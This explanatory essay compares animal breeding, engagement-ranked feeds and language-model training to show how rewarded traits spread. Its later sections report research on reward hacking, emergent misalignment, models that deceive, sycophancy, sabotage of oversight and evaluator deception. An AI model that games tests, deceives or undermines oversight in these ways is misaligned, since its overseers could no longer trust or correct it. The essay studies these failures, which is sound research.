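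Other species allow a more direct comparison of group and individual selection. The review that describes Muir's hens also reports that selecting groups of flour beetles changed population size, while selecting individuals did not. Leaf area in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant, likewise responded to group selection but not to individual selection. According to the review, such results suggest that genes which help the individual tend to harm its neighbours.

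Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are the usual example of harm to the selected animal itself. In a 2014 study, Zuidhof and colleagues raised strains from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same diets. At 56 days the birds averaged about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. Because the diets were the same, most of the difference must be genetic.

The evidence on lameness comes from a separate 2008 survey of British flocks by Knowles and colleagues. At an average age of 40 days, about 28% of the birds walked poorly and 3% could hardly walk, and the main risk factors were related to fast growth. The survey did not include the older strains, so it can't measure how much lameness breeding has added. Rapid growth, the trait breeders wanted, may itself cause lameness by overloading the legs, rather than being linked to it by a chance association between genes. If so, selecting for faster growth will keep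 producing lameness unless breeders also select for sound legs.

### Feeds that rank by engagement

A social media feed ranks posts by what users are likely to do with them. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Each is a proxy for whether the user wanted to see the tweet, but an infuriating tweet can get a reply as easily as a useful one.

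In 2021 the *Washington Post* reported, from leaked company documents, that since 2017 Facebook's ranking score had counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. Facebook later lowered the weight of the angry reaction and in 2020 set it to zero. The newspaper reported that the company's data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the content changed when the company changed the score, but it is a press account of internal research that outsiders can't fully check.

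Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran a more open test in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets, with the two sets mixed in random order. This comparison controls for whom people follow, which earlier studies of emotion and engagement often did not.

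The table gives the main differences between the ranked tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations. The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance.

| What participants judged | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | n/a | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political group | n/a | +0.24 |
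| Reader's feelings towards the opposing group | n/a | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If anger scores followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the recent tweets, and the average ranked political tweet angrier than about 77% of the recent political ones. Participants preferred the recent political tweets to the ones Twitter chose. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so this proxy was apparently rising while users' stated satisfaction with political tweets fell.

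The experiment doesn't establish why anger rose. Angry wording might itself draw replies, or angry tweets might tend to be about topics that draw replies however people write about them. To find out, researchers would need to change the wording and keep the topic the same, as Andersson changed only the tail.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by how much that user wanted to see them. This made the feed less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranking, but mostly by removing tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced it without increasing exposure to the user's own side. Users' stated preferences were therefore another imperfect proxy, at least for anyone who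 wants feeds to expose people to opposing views.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they judged every tweet instead of scrolling past some. A change in feelings after reading one tweet also does not show a lasting change in attitude. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation over up to three months.

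### When authors adapt

The audit measures how ranking changes the mix of tweets that people have already written. Authors may also learn which posts spread and write more of them. Ranking corresponds to the selection term of the Price equation, and the change in authors' habits to the transmission term.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one can miss much of the effect of authors adapting to ranking. Suppose 20% of the posts from the accounts someone follows are angry, and ranking doubles the odds that a post in the feed is angry. The chronological feed is then 20% angry and the ranked feed 33%, a gap of 13 points. If authors adapt until 30% of their posts are angry, the ranked feed rises to 46%. The gap is now 16 points, but the ranked feed's angry share is 26 points higher than it would have been without ranking or adaptation. The chronological feed has also become angrier,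 so it no longer shows what an unranked platform would look like.

Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't capture this. In a 2021 study, Brady and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users and found some evidence that authors do adapt. People whose expressions of outrage had drawn more likes and retweets tended to express more outrage later. That is consistent with learning from feedback, though the Twitter data are observational. In two smaller experiments by the same researchers, social feedback affected how much outrage people expressed.

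### How far breeding resembles training

The breeder's formula has a fairly close counterpart in gradient-based training. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model's parameters raises some quantity fastest. If a training step of size $\eta$ follows the gradient of average reward $R$, the change in the average level of a trait $T$ is approximately

$$\Delta T\approx\eta\,\nabla T\cdot\nabla R=\eta\,\lVert\nabla T\rVert\,\lVert\nabla R\rVert\cos\phi,$$

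where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine does the same job as the genetic correlation. It is positive if the changes that raise reward also tend to raise the trait, zero if the two are unrelated to first order, and negative if they conflict. (Common training algorithms rescale the gradient, so the match is only approximate.)

Pleiotropy also has a counterpart in models, since the same parameters contribute to many behaviours. Linkage corresponds more loosely to habits that happen to appear in the same responses. If a model usually restates the question when it checks its arithmetic, rewarding correct answers may strengthen both habits. The link can weaken if the model starts to show either habit without the other.

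The comparison is weaker over longer periods. Breeders can often treat genetic correlations as roughly stable for a few generations, but in training the angle between the gradients can change with every update. The internal features that Soubki and colleagues tracked also soon levelled off. Predicting later change by multiplying the first step by 20 is therefore even riskier for a language model than for a herd.

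Breeding and training also differ in how new variation arises. Mutations occur regardless of what the breeder wants, and the breeder can only choose among the resulting animals. A training algorithm instead calculates a change to each parameter that should raise the reward. During supervised fine-tuning, developers can also train the model on responses it would almost never have written itself, which is more like bringing in animals from another herd than selecting within one.

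Chance is easier to rule out in AI training than in breeding. Belyaev's experiment produced one tame line over several decades, and nobody can rerun it from 1959 to see whether white patches would become common again. AI researchers can start several runs from the same model, vary the random choices and compare the results with a control, as Soubki and colleagues did in their experiment with suggested answers.

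A feed's ranking system, like best-of-N, doesn't change authors unless they respond to it, while reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the responses. Authors can also ignore the ranking, leave the platform, or decide that attention isn't worth the anger. A language model in training can't opt out, because the algorithm applies the update whatever the model's responses contain.

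## How does a trait spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded?

Rewarding a trait in one setting may strengthen it in others, and may also change behaviours that developers think of as separate. Developers often train new models on text that existing models wrote, so a trait can also reach a model that was never rewarded for it.

### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked the team to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common.

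By then, goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher. But OpenAI doesn't report testing whether adding a goblin to an answer raised its score, so the higher scores may have come partly from a playfulness that accompanied the goblins.

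This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. Yet during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. If 7.8% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of other responses mention goblins, and both rates triple, the Nerdy rate rises by almost 16 percentage points and the other by only 0.2. But the other settings produce 39 times as many responses, so they account for a third of the additional responses that mention goblins.

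OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The company also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

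OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward makes a tic more common in a model's outputs, and training on those outputs reinforces it. Training on a model's outputs would by itself only keep the tic at its existing level. The tic grows if the new model is trained with the reward again, or if developers train mainly on the high-scoring outputs. For example, if each generation of rewarded training multiplies the odds of a tic by 1.5, and the next generation learns the new level from reused text, the odds after four generations are about five times the original. If the developer removes the reward after two generations, the odds stay at 2.25 times the original.

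OpenAI therefore removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when they are clearly relevant.

The account is good evidence that the reward favoured these words and that they became more common where the reward didn't apply. The causes are partly inferred, since OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward and no version of GPT-5.5 trained on filtered data, so we can't tell how much of the persistence came from reused outputs. All the figures are OpenAI's own, given as percentages without the underlying counts.

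### Warmer models make more errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether training one trait changes a different one. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with language models and rewrote the models' replies to be warmer while keeping the content. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

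The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. Warmth training raised the chance of an error by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. (The paper's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is more than these averages.)

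The gap in error rates between warm and original models widened when users revealed more about themselves. The table shows this gap, estimated in separate regressions.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 points |
| An emotion | 9 points |
| Sadness in particular | 12 points |
| A false belief, such as that London is the capital of France | 11 points |
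| A false belief and an emotion | 12 points |

The models became more sycophantic as they became warmer, even though nobody had trained them to agree with users. By contrast, OpenAI may have unwittingly trained GPT-4o to agree with users in its April 2025 update.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one test. Their answers were shorter, but a 7-point gap in error rate remained after adjusting for length. Fine-tuning in general did not explain the gap either, because when the researchers retrained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the results ranged from a 3-point rise in error rate to a 13-point fall.

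The warm rewriting may have softened some corrections and so directly taught the models to agree, and the cold versions don't exclude this. But another experiment makes it less likely to be the whole explanation. When the researchers instructed two models to be warm without retraining them, errors also rose, though by a smaller amount and less consistently. The models apparently already associated warmth with going along with the user, much as two traits can be genetically correlated before a breeder selects for one of them.

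### Bad code and bad advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. On questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

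A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The larger set better measures how far the behaviour spread.

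The experiment had two control models. One was trained on secure code, and the other was trained on the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request prevented broad misalignment in the second model because it gave a non-malicious reason for writing insecure code.

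This was supervised fine-tuning, but Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect through reward. At OpenAI, they trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded insecure code or wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance. Misalignment increased as training went on, although a reward carries much less information than an example answer. Rewarding accurate answers did not have this effect. Because the experimenters deliberately rewarded bad answers, the result bears on how far a rewarded fault spreads but gives little evidence about how often ordinary rewards favour one.

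Later work makes the original controls look less reassuring. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of bad and harmless data, then changed the test questions to resemble the bad data. In the code experiments, they asked for the answer as a Python string or presented the question as class material. Where only a dataset's fish recipes were poisonous, they gave the questions a sea or fishing setting.

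| Model and training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | Up to 9% on a single question |

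Diluting the bad data made the misbehaviour hard to find but did not eliminate it. The third and fourth rows also suggest that a clean result on standard questions can depend on which questions were asked. These models had learned to misbehave in more than just insecure code, but they didn't do so everywhere, since cues from the training data determined when the misbehaviour appeared. The effect also varies between models. GPT-4o trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time, even with a teaching prompt.

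Several studies from 2026 question how reliable the measurements are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. At first, training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again.

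*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers after training on data that was odd but harmless. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers were misaligned (5.9%), and after training on scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 were (4.5%). These rates are close to the 4% it cites for one experiment with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that models with similar rates can behave quite differently. The effect has now appeared in many experiments, but comparing its size between them is risky.

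### From cheating on tests to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking is a more natural route to broad misbehaviour, because nobody has to write bad examples. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's coding environments later misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work directly because they didn't have the environments or the model's weights.

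In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. They gave the models programming problems with three ways to cheat the tests. In one version, they described the cheats in detail in the system prompt and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles and papers describing the cheats. As a control, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled.

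In the version with descriptions in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat in most runs. After training on documents, both Olmo models did so, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Broader misbehaviour was much less consistent. The table shows some of the runs where it was most common. The overall score is the average misalignment rate over six evaluations. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the average without the Frame Colleague evaluation.

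| Run | All six evaluations | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, cheats in prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Olmo 32B, cheats in prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 2.2% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |

Most of the misalignment in these runs appeared on one evaluation. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model, differing only in their random choices, had misalignment rates of 65% and 39% on it.

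After training on documents, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo was significantly more misaligned than its control. The difference was less clear for the smaller Olmo, because its control had also become more misaligned. Unlike MacDiarmid and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned, before any cheating had earned reward. In one set of runs that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model became significantly less misaligned.

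Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it was more deceptive, made more things up and sabotaged oversight more often. The habit had spread to behaviours that resemble cheating but had not become general malice.

Even the spread from one cheat to another depends on the model. The research group EleutherAI has built a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. In its *Investigating reward hacking*, training on some exploits made GPT-OSS models use others more often whether or not the prompt asked them to hack, but Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked. Learned reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour, but the open experiments don't support the idea that it usually does.

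### A taste for wolves, passed on in numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. Searching the training data for a word like "goblin" would not catch a trait that spread this way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

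Cloud and colleagues found that this depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the student starts with parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher is a slightly retrained copy with parameters $\theta_0+\Delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on the number task respond to small changes in the parameters, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

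$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The product can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. This guarantee would not apply to a student with different starting weights, because its matrix would be different and $\Delta$ would have no particular meaning for its parameters.

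Moving towards the teacher overall does not ensure that any one trait follows. The trait changes by about $\nabla T\cdot\delta$, which can be positive or negative even if the teacher has more of the trait. (The teachers in the animal experiments were also prompted, not retrained, so the calculation is only an analogy for them.)

Experiments by Nief and colleagues show that the transfer is unreliable. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank controls how many independent directions it can use. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the untrained student named a wolf 9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the student did so 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and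 the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins did not transfer at all. When the researchers retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. The 50% figure came from tests that used the same system prompt as training, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. Without a system prompt, the student trained at that rank named a wolf 13% of the time. Switching off the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

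Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That may be too strong for the original results, which were most reliable in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check whether the same explanation applies. For openly available models, subliminal learning looks like a fragile way for traits to spread, and the more practical worry is that they spread through visible text, as the goblins did.

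### Shared directions or an inferred character

The simplest explanation for all this spread is that different behaviours use some of the same parameters, much as one gene can affect several traits (pleiotropy). Nadaf calls this the accumulation account, because many updates made for a narrow task add up to a broad change as a by-product.

Alternatively, the model may infer what kind of author would write such text. In a hypothetical case, a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that it is playing a malicious assistant, and a malicious assistant is nine times as likely as a careful one to slip in insecure code. Three examples of such code multiply the odds by $9^3=729$, raising the probability from 1% to 88%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the odds would hardly change. A malicious assistant would also give bad medical advice, so the change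 would extend well beyond programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found internal evidence for something like this. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for features of GPT-4o's internal activity that became more active after training on bad advice. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the retrained models. The written reasoning of some of the o3-mini models also included references to a "bad boy" persona.

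*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found a related pattern in other models. Features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became stronger, while those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. But most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection with alignment.

Nadaf looked for the persona before any bad training. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The resulting differences in the model's internal activity shared a few directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared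 directions to the model before fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

That is the most direct causal evidence so far, but it has a serious weakness. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be why it stayed well behaved elsewhere. The results also come from one researcher's work on one model and need independent confirmation.

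Nadaf's gradient measurements fit the accumulation account about as well. He calculated how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. Insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with an educational request did, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared, and ordinary harmless chat pushed the model further in that direction than insecure code did. After full training, the models trained with the educational request gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time and those trained without it 1.8–5.2%, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found in GPT-4o.

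Other findings also fit poorly with the idea that the model infers a character from its training data. *Position* reports misaligned answers after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, which are weak evidence of a malicious author. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) first trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded it for hacking. If misalignment spread because the model took its own cheating as a sign of bad character, the documents should have prevented the spread, but they did not. The model may have absorbed the documents only superficially, as the title suggests. The idea also doesn't easily explain how a love of wolves can be passed on through a list of three-digit numbers, since the list contains no readable evidence that its author loves wolves.

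The two accounts are compatible, because a persona that the model uses in many contexts is a set of shared directions. Nadaf proposed distinguishing them by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects. If the model is inferring a character, bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one, so broad misalignment should increase. If the breadth is only a by-product of learning a narrow task, having less data on each task should reduce it. In his experiment, spreading the data over four subjects increased broad misalignment by more than combining the separate weight changes could explain. That favours an inferred character as the explanation for bad advice, though shared parameters are enough to explain the goblins.

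## Is the fault in the objective or in what the model learned?

The goblin tic in OpenAI's models came partly from the reward for the Nerdy personality and partly from the way training spread the tic to other settings. To prevent another such tic, a developer could change the reward, the training data or the training method. Researchers use the terms outer and inner misalignment partly to choose among these fixes, but they disagree about what the terms mean and whether they help.

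### The original distinction

Hubinger and colleagues define outer misalignment as a gap between the programmers' intentions and the base objective, which is the reward or other score used in training. They define inner misalignment as a gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, which is the goal the trained model pursues.

A model has a mesa-objective only if it is an optimiser, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a good design, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Likewise, a trained model may have an unwanted habit without pursuing any goal, and such a habit is not inner misalignment in this strict sense.

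The GPT-4o update fits outer misalignment well, because a model that did exactly what users' clicks rewarded would sometimes flatter people instead of helping them.

Hint-following does not fit so well. The reward in that experiment marked every sum correctly, so the base objective matched the designers' goal if they wanted right answers. When hints were right 75% of the time, a model that always copied them would average a reward of 0.75, while one that did the sums correctly would get 1. Designers who wanted calculation for its own sake could object that the reward didn't check for it, but calculation still scored highest. There is also no evidence of strict inner misalignment, since copying a letter from the prompt requires no internal search.

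The goblin mentions were outer misalignment to the extent that the reward favoured creature words over the playful style OpenAI wanted. They spread to other settings because of how the model generalised. This spread wasn't inner misalignment in the strict sense, because the model had learned a verbal tic rather than a goal.

### The boat race and reward hacking

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the classic example of reward hacking, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the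 wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which gives an agent points for steps towards a goal so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which behaviour scores highest unless it is "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a value to every position and gives the agent the change in value as it moves. Suppose each metre of track behind the boat is worth one point. Going 50 metres forward earns 50 points and going back loses them, so returning to the same spot earns nothing overall. The exact formula also allows for agents that value later rewards less. The targets in the lagoon, by contrast, gave points again on every lap.

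Stopping the boat from circling would have lowered its score, so the circling was a hack. The fire and the crashes presumably earned no points. They were common because they accompanied the circling, so they were more like hitchhiker traits.

Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as any trait that the reward doesn't explicitly target. That definition would also cover the circling, since nobody designed the score to target it. A more useful test is whether the trait itself earns score and whether that score overstates how well the system did the intended task.

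| Trait | Does the trait itself earn score? | Does the score overstate success? |
|---|---|---|
| Circling in the lagoon | Yes | Yes |
| Flattery rewarded by users' clicks | Probably | Probably |
| Copying hints that are usually right | Yes | No |
| The trait in the simulation where only quality earned reward | No | No |
| Goblins in Nerdy answers | Unknown | Only if the words themselves raised the score |

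A behavior is reward hacking only if it both earns reward and exploits a flaw. Copying hints earned reward without exploiting a flaw, because the copied answers that earned reward were correct.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the term goal misgeneralisation for when an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

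The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this experiment with goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives the model a goal that is an imperfect proxy. Its example is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at producing right answers. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) treats misspecification and misgeneralisation as other names for outer and inner misalignment. This usage drops the requirement that the model be an internal optimiser.

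In CoinRun, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level would have given the agent the same feedback throughout training, so swapping one for the other could not have helped. Langosco and colleagues changed the training data instead, and the agent improved greatly when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find them anywhere.

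The proxy does not need to match the goal perfectly in training. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Similarly, models in the hint experiment learned to copy hints that were wrong half the time. But hint-following is only loosely a case of goal misgeneralisation, because a model that copies a letter shows little of the capability the definition requires.

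### Where to draw the line

John Wentworth (2020), in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, counts every failure to generalise from training to deployment as outer misalignment, as long as the training algorithm found the best-scoring policy. On his view, a developer chooses an objective together with the situations in which to apply it. If some policy gets a perfect score in those situations and misbehaves in others, the training score was a poor proxy for what the developer wanted. Inner misalignment can therefore cause problems only when training fails to find the best policy.

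By this standard, the flattery and the coin are outer failures. So are the goblins outside the Nerdy setting, if a model that used them there could still get a top score in training. Hint-following was a fault of imperfect optimisation, because calculating the answer would have earned more reward than copying the hint in every version of the experiment. If the hints had always been right, copying would have earned as much as calculating, and the same habit would have been an outer failure. Oddly, two models could therefore copy hints equally often and get different labels.

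Ngo objected in the comments on the post that training environments never match deployment exactly, so nearly every problem would count as an outer alignment problem. Wentworth replied that they don't have to match if the training method is robust to the differences that matter. He later added that his critics used "outer alignment" differently from him, applying it to the objective alone and treating generalisation separately. He thought this was reasonable but found the names misleading.

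In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger acknowledged that people, including himself, had begun applying the 2019 terms to models that may not be optimisers. He proposed calling a reward outer-aligned if it would encourage good behaviour given unlimited data, and a model inner-aligned if it behaves well according to that reward. Hint-following is an inner failure under these definitions, because the reward was sound and the trained models performed poorly on it when the hints were wrong.

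Hubinger (2025) defines the two problems differently again in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Outer alignment is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that models do not generalise in misaligned ways. He believes developers have already encountered the inner problem but not really the outer one, because people can still check what current models do. The GPT-4o update is clearly a case of outer misalignment under the 2019 definition, but not under his 2025 definition, because people could recognise the flattery by reading the answers.

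Ngo prefers to classify failures by their cause. A failure is outer if incorrect training rewards mainly caused it, and inner if the main cause was the model's inductive biases, its tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others. One could measure the rewards' role by how much they would have to change to prevent the failure. The alternative is to ask how the original reward would score the behaviour in the new setting, but Ngo points out that there may be several reasonable ways to extend a reward to a setting it was not designed for.

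Whether the goblins look like an outer or an inner failure depends on which reward we apply to ordinary conversations. They score well under the Nerdy reward (an outer failure) but presumably gain nothing under a reward meant for ordinary conversations (an inner failure). We can avoid choosing between rewards by asking what caused the goblins. There would probably have been fewer of them everywhere without the Nerdy reward, so the failure was mainly outer.

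Hint-following fits Ngo's two-cause classification less well. None of the rewards was incorrect, and whether the model learned to copy the hints depended on how reliable they were. Reliability is a property of the data, which Ngo does not list as a separate cause.

### Remedies that can backfire

The distinction is most worth keeping where a remedy for one failure could make another worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans by using one component to predict the consequences of its actions and another to judge those consequences. If the agent performs badly in a new environment because its predictions are poor, improving them should help. But if its judgements are systematically biased, better predictions could make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

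*A misalignment taxonomy*, a forum post that lists five inner and two outer kinds of misalignment, also links causes to remedies. A model that behaves well in training but fails elsewhere for ordinary statistical reasons may need more examples or fewer parameters, while one that performs poorly even in training may need more parameters or longer training. Hint-following is closer to the second case, because copying a hint lost points in training whenever the hint was wrong. That suggests trying a larger model or allowing more than 16 tokens for the answer.

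### Turner's objection

Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, rejects a plan that often goes with the distinction between inner and outer alignment: write an objective that captures what people want, train an AI on it, and make the AI care only about that objective. He argues that each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. He compares the training objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves.

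A developer who wants diamonds might train an AI to care about how many diamonds an expert thinks its plan will produce. The AI then has a reason to deceive the expert, so the developer must design an evaluation that no capable AI could fool. Turner suspects that designing such an evaluation is harder than the whole alignment problem. He would rather train the AI to care about diamonds directly, even if the reward used in training is imperfect. He points out that people did not get their values by adopting the brain's reward system as their goal.

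Turner's approach works well for hint-following. Identifying which behaviour each update strengthened takes account of the reward and the data together, and doesn't require a label for the fault. The approach also allows for the spread of goblin mentions beyond the Nerdy prompt. It matters less for the GPT-4o update, where the developer would need a better reward whichever description is right. Turner's concern about AIs that deceive their evaluators has little bearing on a verbal tic like the goblin mentions.

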